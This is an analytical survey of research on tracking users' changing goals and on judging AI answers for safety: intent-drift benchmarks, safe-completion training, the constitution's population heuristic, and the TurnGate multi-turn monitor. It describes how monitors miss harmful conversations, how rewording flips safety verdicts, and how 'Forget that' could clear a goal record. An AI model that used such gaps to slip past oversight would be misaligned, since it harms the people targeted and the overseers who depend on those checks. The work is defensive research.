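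Tack and colleagues also tried telling the model what the user currently wanted. On database queries with two switches, doing this at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole task came in one message. That recovers two-thirds of the loss. The rest seems to come from having the old material in the conversation, though it amounts to only five of the 100 questions.

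A "switch" in this study may not be a change of goal. Someone who finds a restaurant and then books a table has taken two steps toward the same dinner. For web research, Tack and colleagues required the answer to the earlier task to lead naturally to the next one. Their figures are therefore evidence of how well models follow a change of request, but the purpose behind the requests may stay the same. Each user message also contains only one kind of change, and users never withdraw something without replacing it.

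### Defining and testing intent drift

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, include withdrawals. They represent the user's intent as a set of goals *G*, which three kinds of edit can change:

- Add(*g*): *G*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ ∪ {*g*}
- Delete(*g*): *G*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ \ {*g*}
- Replace(*g*, *g*′): *G*ₜ₊₁ = (*G*ₜ \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}

The items can be quite small, such as which programming language to use, so many of them are requirements for a task and not goals in the fuller sense. The landlord's first four messages would produce this record:

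| Message | Edit | Active afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the ledger | Ledger |
| 2 | Add the reference | Ledger, reference |
| 3 | Replace the reference with a demand | Ledger, demand |
| 4 | Add finding her employer | Ledger, demand, employer |

A check that uses this record could stop an agent from sending the reference letter after message 3, which Task Shield would allow.

Intent drift, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is the failure in which parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the answer or action. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, use the same term for the user's own change of mind. Their test for such a change is useful whatever we call it. If *S*₁ is the set of the user's commitments before a message and *S*₂ is the set afterward, the user has changed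 course when

*S*₁ ⊄ *S*₂,

that is, when at least one earlier commitment is missing from the later set. The landlord's third message meets this condition. His fourth doesn't, because it only adds something.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to database queries by 12 models. After the user changed the request, at least 94.9% of each model's new queries had dropped or replaced something, but only about 45% to 55% gave the right result. A query counts toward the first figure if it drops or replaces anything at all, and it can give the wrong result because of an earlier mistake, so the gap doesn't show that models notice changes and then handle them badly. In one example, a user asks for coaches with disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010, then removes the date limit. Two models removed it correctly but still got the answer wrong, because they had been using the coach's own record when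 the user meant the team's.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to detect outdated goals more directly. They planted two kinds of material in it. A variant is a value that the user later replaces, and a decoy is a requirement that the user later withdraws. They kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. An assistant that follows a withdrawn requirement should therefore lose credit, although a low score doesn't prove that the assistant followed one.

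Eight models attempted 125 tasks, which included code, math, database queries and summaries. When the final task came in one message, the models earned full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks. In the hardest conversations where the request changed, they did so on 18% to 26%. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59.2% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 22.4%. About a third of the tasks have graded scores that rarely reach full marks, so even an excellent model would be well short of 100%.

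The hard conversations were long, so Zhang and colleagues built a control with the same number of turns but no changes. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with everything in a single message, 0.734 on the control, and 0.469 on the changing conversations, whose difficulty they don't state. Length alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss. But on 21 math problems, the model scored 0.667 on both the control and the changing conversations.

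In the control, the user also gives all the final requirements in the first message. In the changing conversations, the user adds some of them along the way, so the difference between 0.734 and 0.469 may be partly due to the difficulty of learning the task gradually.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, separated these effects on 414 tasks. The average accuracy of eight models fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the user revealed a task over several messages without changing it, and to 49.9% when the user also proposed and accepted a change. Tack and colleagues found a much smaller loss from two reveals, so the effect of gradual disclosure evidently varies a lot with the test. Still, Chen and colleagues' result is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop in IntentFlux to outdated goals.

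They also found that a proposed change can reduce accuracy even if the user decides against it. Suppose a user asks for the price of four bags, considers buying two, and then decides to stay with four. The task hasn't changed, but average accuracy in conversations like this was 47.4%, lower than when the user accepted the change. Some of that loss comes from the extra messages, since two harmless clarifications reduced accuracy to 51.0%. But adding a rejected proposal also reduced accuracy when everything was in one message, from 91.7% to 84.2%.

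Chen and colleagues suggest that models confuse what someone has mentioned with what is in effect. An overseer could make the same mistake by always recording the latest thing a user mentions as the goal. If the landlord had written, "Maybe I should just demand the money. No, let's stick with the reference," his goals would not have changed by the end of the message.

### Keeping a list of active goals

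A common way to handle a long conversation is to summarize it. Zhang and colleagues compared two systems that do this with their own system, StateForge. One keeps a rolling summary, and the other compacts the history in two stages. In StateForge, a model updates a list of the user's active goals after every message. StateForge also removes conclusions that depended on a goal the user has dropped. These are the average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks, with changing conversations of medium difficulty.

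| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true list | 0.549 |
| The final task in one message | 0.778 |

The summaries made little difference. A summary may accurately report that the landlord asked for both a reference and a demand, but still leave the model to work out which he wants now. The list gave a clearer improvement of 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171).

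Even the true list recovered less than half of the loss. The model still saw the whole conversation, including everything the user had replaced or withdrawn. Keeping only the true list and removing the conversation would roughly reproduce the one-message condition, which scored 0.778. In practice, though, a system would have to infer the list, and it could not check it without the conversation.

It is also unclear whether the list itself caused the improvement. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428, while the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, too close to tell apart. The true list scored 0.551 in the same run, so an accurate list helps. But a designer might get as much from a well-written recap as from StateForge's inferred list.

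A live test with simulated users suggests a cheaper remedy. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.697 on 100 tasks in which it used tools and the user's requirements didn't change, and 0.594 when they did. When the user restated all the final requirements at the end, the average was 0.720. An assistant could often get the same information by asking the user to confirm what they want before it acts. (The share of tasks completed in full was 19% in all three conditions, so the differences are in partial credit.)

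The model that keeps the list has to be reasonably capable. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.399 on the tasks with a nine-billion-parameter tracker, which was statistically indistinguishable from its 0.428 with a full-sized one. It scored 0.312 with a four-billion-parameter tracker, about the size of NVIDIA's safety classifier, and 0.156 with a two-billion-parameter one. Both are below the 0.367 it scored with no list in the earlier run, so a bad list may well be worse than none. Training can help. In a test with a different scoring protocol, it raised a two-billion-parameter tracker from 0.266 to 0.445.

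### Dropped goals and safety verdicts

Tack et al. and Zhang et al. both measure whether an assistant completes the user's task, not whether it can judge if a request is safe. The strongest models now available are also newer than the ones they tested, and may do better. An error that ruins a database query, such as the wrong year, often does not affect whether the request is safe. A classifier might therefore handle changing goals better than one would expect from these scores.

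A record designed for completing tasks could also make a classifier worse. An assistant should stop acting on a goal that the user has withdrawn, but that goal may still be evidence of what the user is trying to achieve. Suppose the landlord asks for a letter threatening to embarrass his tenant at work, says "Forget that", and then asks who her employer is. A list of active goals would contain only the last, harmless-looking question. StateForge would also delete any conclusions drawn from the threat.

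A safety classifier would do better with a list that keeps withdrawn goals, marks them as withdrawn, and records when the user dropped them and what the user said. Otherwise, anyone could clear the record by typing "Forget that". The classifier would also have to avoid holding a dropped request against someone who really has changed their mind. The switching rule allows for both possibilities because it gives older evidence less weight without discarding it, but its result depends on how often people who say "Forget that" mean it.

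## The case for judging the answer rather than the aim

An overseer has to decide whether to believe a record of a user's goals, however carefully a designer made it. Users can lie about what they want, and "Forget that" looks the same whether or not they mean it. But the overseer can read the assistant's whole answer, and could base the verdict on what that answer would make possible, without deciding what the user intended.

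The landlord's fourth request is to find out where his former tenant works. If the assistant names her employer, he can write to her there, whatever reasons he has given. An explanation of how courts help creditors collect would be of little use for embarrassing her. An overseer can see this difference without knowing whether he wants the money, the embarrassment or both.

### Training a model to limit its answers

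Yuan and others at OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on the principle of judging the answer rather than the aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. It illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered the first, which reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which begins by asking how to light the charge at a distance. Anyone who was refused could have tried again with drier wording.

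GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even in response to the first prompt. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. This is a safe completion, an answer that helps as much as it can while leaving out what would enable harm.

In the first of two training stages, the model imitates examples written by a reasoning model that is given the relevant safety policy. The reasoning model chooses among answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. The examples leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model being trained has to learn it.

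The second stage is reinforcement learning. Graders score each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A severe or definite violation of the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation loses part of its reward. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. Suppose a full answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favors the overview. The best reward in the AIMS study also multiplied its parts, but one of them was the accuracy of an intent statement, which this reward doesn't include.

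OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match this approach. Under the old policy, a model refused requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and prompts that came too close to such requests. The new test, "meaningful facilitation", is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may now describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, for example, but may not give instructions someone could follow.

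Intent still matters in one case, when a user clearly states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. A stated goal therefore counts for more when it is harmful than when it is innocent. That seems right to me as a rule of evidence, since far more people have a reason to fake an innocent goal than a harmful one.

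### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Because these models differ in much more than their safety training, the researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in that training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each prompt.

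GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures there were probably of low severity.

For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they also had three to five people compare each pair of answers. The reviewers judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

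| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, and it mainly showed a gain in helpfulness. Some of the automatic graders' results on helpfulness are less impressive than they look. On malicious prompts, the controlled model's safe answers improved by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a model can gain a point on that scale by explaining itself, because a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with safety education scores 2, even if it doesn't help with the user's task.

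The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is an advantage of grading answers by severity, because training a model only on when to refuse doesn't teach it to leave anything out when it complies.

Later OpenAI documents keep safe completion but don't rely on it alone. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes categories of instruction that call for "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI aimed its cybersecurity safeguards at making malicious use harder at scale while leaving room for everyday security work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines the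 model's own refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of misuse, and it treats accounts it considers higher risk differently. Two people who send the same request may therefore get different treatment, because OpenAI still judges the person who asks.

### One response for everyone who sends a message

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reaches a related position through a different argument. Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves or their intentions, so the document suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and asking which response would be best for everyone who might plausibly have sent it. Since many people do send similar messages, a decision about how to respond is closer to a policy than to an individual choice.

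Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may mean harm, but most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can say which products to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. The possible harm matters as well as the proportion of people who mean harm. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm.

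The constitution gives no formula, but its advice resembles a standard one. Write *m* for the message and everything before it, *g* for what a sender may be trying to do, and *B* and *H* for the benefit and harm of a response *a*. The best response is the one with the highest value of

Σ P(*g* | *m*) × [*B*(*a*, *g*) − *H*(*a*, *g*)], summed over all *g*.

This formula still includes aims, but the overseer no longer picks one and acts as if it were true.

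A sender's explanation can still matter even if nobody can check it. Askell and colleagues point out that it changes how likely each interpretation is, and that someone who gets help by lying takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. That shift in responsibility affects how much to blame the assistant, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the tenant.

### A hundred landlords

Suppose 100 landlords have sent the fourth message after a conversation like this one. Of these, 95 want to collect a debt lawfully and 5 want to harass a former tenant. A full answer, which names the employer, is worth 1 unit to each lawful sender and does 30 units of harm for each harasser. Pointing to lawful routes, such as the procedures for collecting a court judgment, is worth 0.7 to each lawful sender and does 1 unit of harm per harasser. (All the figures are invented, and the harassers' own satisfaction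 counts for nothing.)

| Response | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the employer | 95 × 1 = 95 | 5 × 30 = 150 | −55 |
| Point to lawful routes | 95 × 0.7 = 66.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 61.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who wrote down the most likely intent for each of the 100 senders would write "The user wants to collect a debt lawfully" every time and be right 95 times. If it then allowed the full answer because that aim is acceptable, it would get the worst result in the table. That accuracy is excellent for a system that infers intent, but it isn't enough here because the harm from the five errors far outweighs the benefit from the 95 correct guesses.

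The choice also doesn't require a precise estimate of how many landlords are harassers. If their share is *p*, the net value per sender is 1 − 31*p* for naming the employer and 0.7 − 1.7*p* for pointing to lawful routes. Pointing to lawful routes is the best of the three responses whenever *p* is between about 1% and 41%, so a designer needs to know only that harassers are a small minority but more than one in a hundred.

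Judging the answer also doesn't require ranking a sender's goals. Suppose the five harassers want their money too, so that a useful answer has the same legitimate value to them as to the others. Naming the employer then comes to −50 and pointing to lawful routes comes to 65, so pointing to lawful routes is still the better choice. This is a clear advantage over any method that has to identify a main purpose, since a landlord may want both the $900 and the trouble at work.

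Earlier messages still matter because they change who is likely to be asking. If the landlord had first asked for a letter threatening to embarrass his tenant, perhaps half the people who would send that whole conversation are harassers. Pointing to lawful routes would then score 35 − 50 = −15, and refusing would be better. Askell and colleagues similarly say that Claude should refuse a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, and that it may stay warier for the rest of the conversation even if he says he was joking.

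The source of the harm figure is harder to explain. The 30 units represent the harm a harasser does with an employer's name, and estimating that requires thinking about what harassers want. The calculation has replaced a question about this landlord with one about landlords in general. I think the second question is easier, since a company can study many conversations and their consequences, but nobody can settle it by reading the answer alone.

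### Helpfulness still depends on aims

The figure of 0.7 has the same problem, because lawful routes are worth that much only to people who want to collect a debt. A landlord who wants to go to a tenant's office to return her forgotten coat would have no use for an explanation of court procedures.

Askell and colleagues describe several kinds of things a person wants from a response. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person wants from this interaction, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the deeper objectives behind the request. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix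 them. Background desiderata are standards the person might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the same programming language.

The landlord's immediate desire is the name of an employer, the final goal may be the $900, and an unstated standard is probably that collecting the money shouldn't cost more than $900. An assistant that withholds the name needs the final goal to find a good substitute. The more often a system redirects people, the more it depends on information about their goals. Safe completion depends on this information by design, because *h* includes support for the user's underlying goals. The constitution also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and recommends asking when the request is truly ambiguous.

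A designer could accept all this and still judge whether an answer is safe without considering the user's aims. A guess about those aims would then affect which safe answer the assistant gives, but could never make an unsafe answer acceptable. A wrong guess would produce a useless reply about court procedures, which is much less harmful than giving a harasser an address.

Judging the answer rather than the aim works less well for AI agents. The e-mail containing an agent's notes to Alice was a leak only because the user hadn't asked for it, so a check for planted instructions still needs the user's request.

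### The same task with different aims

Even for ordinary answers, one might object that a good assistant should give a security engineer more than it gives a burglar. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. Its 805 prompts are divided into 115 sets, each of which presents the same underlying task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the results, confirming almost unanimously that the versions in each set shared a topic and had the intended aims.

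The matching matters because ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and difficulty, so a model may seem to respond to intent when it is responding to technical vocabulary.

Uppaal and colleagues score each answer as safe (*S* = 1) or unsafe (*S* = 0), and define Triplet Safety over *N* sets as

Triplet Safety = (1/*N*) Σ *S*(benign) × *S*(dual-use) × *S*(malicious).

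A set counts toward Triplet Safety only if all three answers are safe. Suppose two models each give safe answers to 80% of prompts. If the first model's failures all fall on the same fifth of the tasks, its Triplet Safety is 80%. If the second model never fails twice on the same task, its Triplet Safety is 40%, even though its average safety is the same. Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

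Uppaal and colleagues measure usefulness by multiplying safety by helpfulness, much as OpenAI's reward does. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the 20 models together averaged 0.42. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a prompt safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. Most of the loss on dual-use prompts therefore came from unsafe answers, and little came from safe answers that were too cautious to be useful.

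The most important result for safe completion concerns the kind of answer. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts into four kinds. Outright refusals were very rare. These are the averages for the other three kinds.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
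| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point with the steps removed. This weakens the case for any policy that treats a high-level overview as the safe compromise. The answer about lawful debt collection instead changes the task and helps with the new one in detail, so it belongs to the safer second group.

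The comparison has a weakness, though, because the kind of answer was left to the models. If they tend to be vaguer on especially dangerous topics, general answers would have a high unsafe rate even if vagueness made them safer. To test this, someone would have to write all three kinds of answer to the same prompts. The automatic grader is also least reliable on dual-use prompts, where its harm ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed among themselves by 0.56.

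The paraphrases show that current models still have the problem that OpenAI found in o3. Given five wordings of the same dual-use request, models gave safe answers to all five in 53% of cases and unsafe answers to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. Uppaal and colleagues later showed the models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked how one should respond. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, which means that it could identify the right policy but hadn't followed it. A separate check on the finished answer might catch this kind of error.

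The ideal behind the benchmark is also open to doubt. Uppaal and colleagues want full help for benign versions and limited help for the others, but a person with a harmful aim can send the benign version. If all three versions ask for the same content, a careful attacker can get whatever the most generous answer provides. Strictness on the other versions affects only people who don't hide what they want, though stopping them is still worthwhile. Rewarding a benign framing is safer when the framing changes what the user needs, as when someone asks how to remove private details from a file rather than how to find them.

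### Judging the answers together

Someone can also combine individually acceptable answers into something harmful. A safety score for the latest answer alone won't reveal this, so a system that judges answers has to consider them together. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called TurnGate that does so. It reads the conversation, the latest message and the assistant's draft answer, then decides whether to show the user the draft.

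For a harmful objective *g*, let Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) be 1 if the conversation up to message *t*, including the draft, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. The monitor should step in at

*t*\* = the first *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1,

with *t*\* = ∞ if there is no such message. Before *t*\*, the user doesn't yet have enough, and blocking costs some usefulness. After *t*\*, it is too late. Two users can send identical messages and have different values of *t*\*, because one assistant gave away the last missing detail and the other offered only general advice.

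Shen and colleagues built their test from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting points in chemistry and cybersecurity, and simulated 20 conversations from each. TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate the correct decision at each message. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking at *t*\* and penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation. The table compares it with four alternatives on conversations from starting points that weren't used in its training.

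| Monitor | Blocked at the right message | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41% | 41% | 18% | 17% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28% | 63% | 9% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 29% | 30% | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, answers included | 14% | 7% | 79% | 17% |
| Llama Guard | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

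TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, though half of those blocks came earlier than necessary. GPT-5.2 with the answers included blocked the same share of harmless conversations as TurnGate but missed more than four times as many harmful ones. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, had a low false alarm rate because it hardly ever blocked anything.

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs access to the answers. This is convincing in principle because *t*\* depends on the answers, but the table doesn't demonstrate it. GPT-5.2 missed more when given the answers than when given only the user's messages, and it blocked less of everything. The two setups also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers. Training on the right message evidently made a large difference, but the main comparison includes no version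 of TurnGate trained without the answers.

TurnGate also performed worse outside its training conditions. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations and blocked 14% of the harmless ones. After training only on cybersecurity, it missed 41% of the harmful chemistry conversations and blocked 26% of the harmless ones. When a live attacker could back up and try another route, 26% of attacks succeeded in one round of attempts and nearly 68% in five, still fewer than with the other defenses.

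This method still depends partly on the user's aim. The definition of *t*\* needs a harmful objective *g*, which in the test data came from the conversation's starting point. Shen and colleagues set *t*\* to ∞ for every conversation with a harmless starting point because the simulated user's aim was harmless. They didn't check whether the same answers would have been enough for someone else's harmful purpose. The monitor has to learn the distinction between harmless and harmful aims from the text, so it may be learning to recognize intent as well as dangerous content.

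The criterion helps only a little in the landlord's case. He already knows about the debt and can write a letter himself, so the employer's name is the last thing he needs to embarrass his tenant, and *t*\* = 4 if the answer supplies it. But he may also need the name to collect the debt from her wages. Sufficiency works best for information with few uses besides a harmful one. An employer's name has many uses, and someone still has to weigh them, as in the calculation with 100 landlords.

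TurnGate also treats the conversation as a single attempt at a single objective, and a block ends the conversation. If the landlord then asked for a birthday poem, he wouldn't get one. Shen and colleagues say the framework could allow a conversation to continue after a block, and they leave longer conversations with several intents to future work, along with answers that redirect the user instead of refusing.

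## How many aims real conversations have

TurnGate treats a conversation as one attempt at one objective, and an intent statement can include only one main goal. These simplifications matter little if nearly all real conversations have a single aim. Several studies of real users provide evidence on how common that is, although each counts something slightly different.

### Short conversations and long ones

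Many chatbot conversations are too short to have many aims. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users shared publicly and compares them with two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. If a user's message and the reply count as one turn, conversations average 1.61 turns in WildChat, 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 4.62 in ShareChat. The median in both older collections is one turn, so at least half of the conversations in each have only one user message. If each message introduced at most one new aim, WildChat's conversations would average no more than 1.61 aims.

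A single message can have two aims, such as getting a spreadsheet formula and a birthday poem. But when someone asks one question and leaves, one sentence will usually describe what they want.

These averages understate how much of an overseer's work involves long conversations, because a classifier that judges every message makes more judgments in longer conversations. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to coding assistants built into their editors. Of the 11,579 sessions, 58% had three messages or fewer. Those sessions can have contained at most 27% of the messages, so such a classifier would have made at least 73% of its judgments in sessions with four or more messages.

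Many long sessions may have a single aim that took a lot of work, though. Only 5.86% of the developers' messages asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing work and 24.00% reported that something was broken. Tang and colleagues also found that 29.87% of messages needed more than one label, but these labels, like the functions that Bunt counted, describe what a message does and don't represent separate aims. For example, a message that points to a configuration file and asks for a database connection gets one label for supplying information and another for making a request.

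### Direct counts

Yan and colleagues counted aims by having a language model, Qwen3-8B, list the distinct intentions in each conversation. The median was two for conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Conversation length explains only part of this difference. Perplexity's conversations were very short, but Gemini's averaged 4.92 turns, slightly more than Claude's 4.49.

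Three of the researchers checked 133 intentions the model had identified in 64 English conversations, about two per conversation, and judged 96% of them correct. This suggests that the model rarely invented intentions, but it doesn't show how many it missed. The medians may also be too high for ordinary use, because people chose which conversations to share, and those were much longer than the ones in WildChat.

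The count was much higher in coding sessions. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, used language models to identify intents (outcomes or pieces of information that the user wanted) in 89 sessions with coding agents. They found 491 intents, with a median of 5 per session and a range of 1 to 16. The median session had 6 user messages, so there was nearly one intent per message. But the researchers included only sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, which excludes sessions where the user asked for one thing and got it without any problem.

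Many of these intents are also steps in the same piece of work. In one session, a user asked for a small patch to a command, a new branch to hold the patch, a review of the patch, and a short hint that the review suggested adding. Kim and colleagues count four intents, although the user probably had the same reason for all of them, which was to improve the command. They recorded 230 conditions that led users to raise or drop intents, and 137 of these required only that the user had already got something else they wanted. A median of five intents is good evidence that one sentence leaves out a lot of what coding users ask for, but a hierarchy could place many of the missing items under one main purpose.

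### Moves from one message to the next

Another approach is to look at how users get from one message to the next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OnePred*, did this in order to train a model to predict a user's next message. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the moves into four kinds:

- **Deepening:** the user stays on the topic and asks for more.
- **Application:** the user asks for something to be made from the previous answer.
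- **Associated shift:** the user moves to a different but connected topic.
- **Challenge:** the user disputes the answer.

Deepening accounted for over half of the moves. Application and associated shift together made up about 40% (the paper gives "nearly 40%" in one place and "over 40%" in another). Fewer moves than that start a new aim, because an application can serve the original one. Someone who asks for facts about a disease and then for a leaflet based on them, for example, has probably wanted the leaflet all along. Associated shifts are more likely to start new aims, but the combined figure doesn't show how many there were.

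The figure also leaves out the clearest changes of aim. Chen and colleagues removed conversations whose next message was a random jump to another topic, because they wanted messages that a model could reasonably predict. Of about 148,000 WildChat conversations that passed the first filters, the next filter kept only 29,200, mainly because the next messages in the others seemed unpredictable. Each remaining conversation contributed only one move, the one to the message being predicted. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often users change the subject in general.

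Even infrequent shifts add up over a conversation. If each message after the first starts a new aim with probability *q*, and these events are independent, the chance that a conversation of *n* messages has only one aim is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

For six messages, this is 59% if *q* is 0.1 and 33% if *q* is 0.2. (Both values are invented, since none of these studies provides a good estimate of *q*.)

### Dividing a conversation into goals

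A study of AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave and expenses, comes closest to measuring *q*. Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, wanted to know how often the assistant met an employee's goal, so they first had to decide where each goal began. Their method, goal segmentation, gives every turn a yes-or-no label for whether it starts a new goal. The first turn always does. If *b*ⱼ is 1 when turn *j* starts a new goal and 0 when it continues the last one, a conversation of *N* turns has

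*K* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ goals, with *n* = *N*.

In one example, an employee asks about a policy, then about a project, then for a translation, so the conversation has three goals. Three language models label each conversation independently, and the majority decides. If all three disagree, a person decides.

About 39% of AIDA's conversations had more than one turn. The other 61% count as having exactly one goal, because each turn gets a single label, even if the employee asked two unrelated questions in it. Piskala and colleagues don't give the average number of goals for the longer conversations. They describe a sample of about 10,000 conversations but report results for only 1,915 goals. Every conversation has at least one goal, so those goals must come from a smaller set of conversations.

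The method also assumes that the turns for each goal are consecutive. If the landlord had gone back to the reference letter after asking for the demand, goal segmentation would have counted the reference twice. A WildChat conversation in the OnePred study by Chen and colleagues is a harder case. Over 13 messages, a user went from the protein content of foods to health conditions, recipes and finally collagen in the skin. The next message asked which foods are best for increasing collagen. That message continues the latest topic but also returns to the first, and a yes-or-no label can't record both.

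Web search researchers encountered this problem much earlier. In 2008, Jones and Klinkner described how people interleave search tasks, switching back and forth between them, and how some tasks are part of larger ones. Piskala and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle interleaving, and suggest representing goals as a graph in future work.

An aim can also continue across conversations. Tang and colleagues found that developers start new sessions to clear old context while continuing the same task. Some ask the assistant to write the opening prompt for the next session. Counting aims per conversation would count the same aim twice, and a classifier given only the second session would have no record of how it began.

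### How often users reverse course

The switching rule for goals that change requires an estimate of how often they change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest relevant collection, which has almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents and more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. A language model assigned each session one of four personas, including the "mind changer", who shifts the overall goal or requirements partway through. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others.

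The persona labels can miss additional aims, so they don't show that more than 90% of sessions have only one. The model has to choose a label based on the dominant pattern of behavior, so a user who reverses course once in a long session may get a label that doesn't reflect this. A user who finishes one task and starts an unrelated one has more than one aim but hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Before choosing a persona, the model has to list every distinct goal in the session, and the number of goals listed would be a better measure.

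The labels are also rather unreliable for such a small category. The model's labels matched the researchers' final labels on 69 of 100 sessions, and two researchers labeling independently agreed on 71 of 90. With that many errors, the true share of mind changers could be much higher or lower. Even a correct label depends on how broadly one describes the goal. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a user first wants to hide a command and then decides to remove it, but the goal stayed the same if it was to stop people from using the command.

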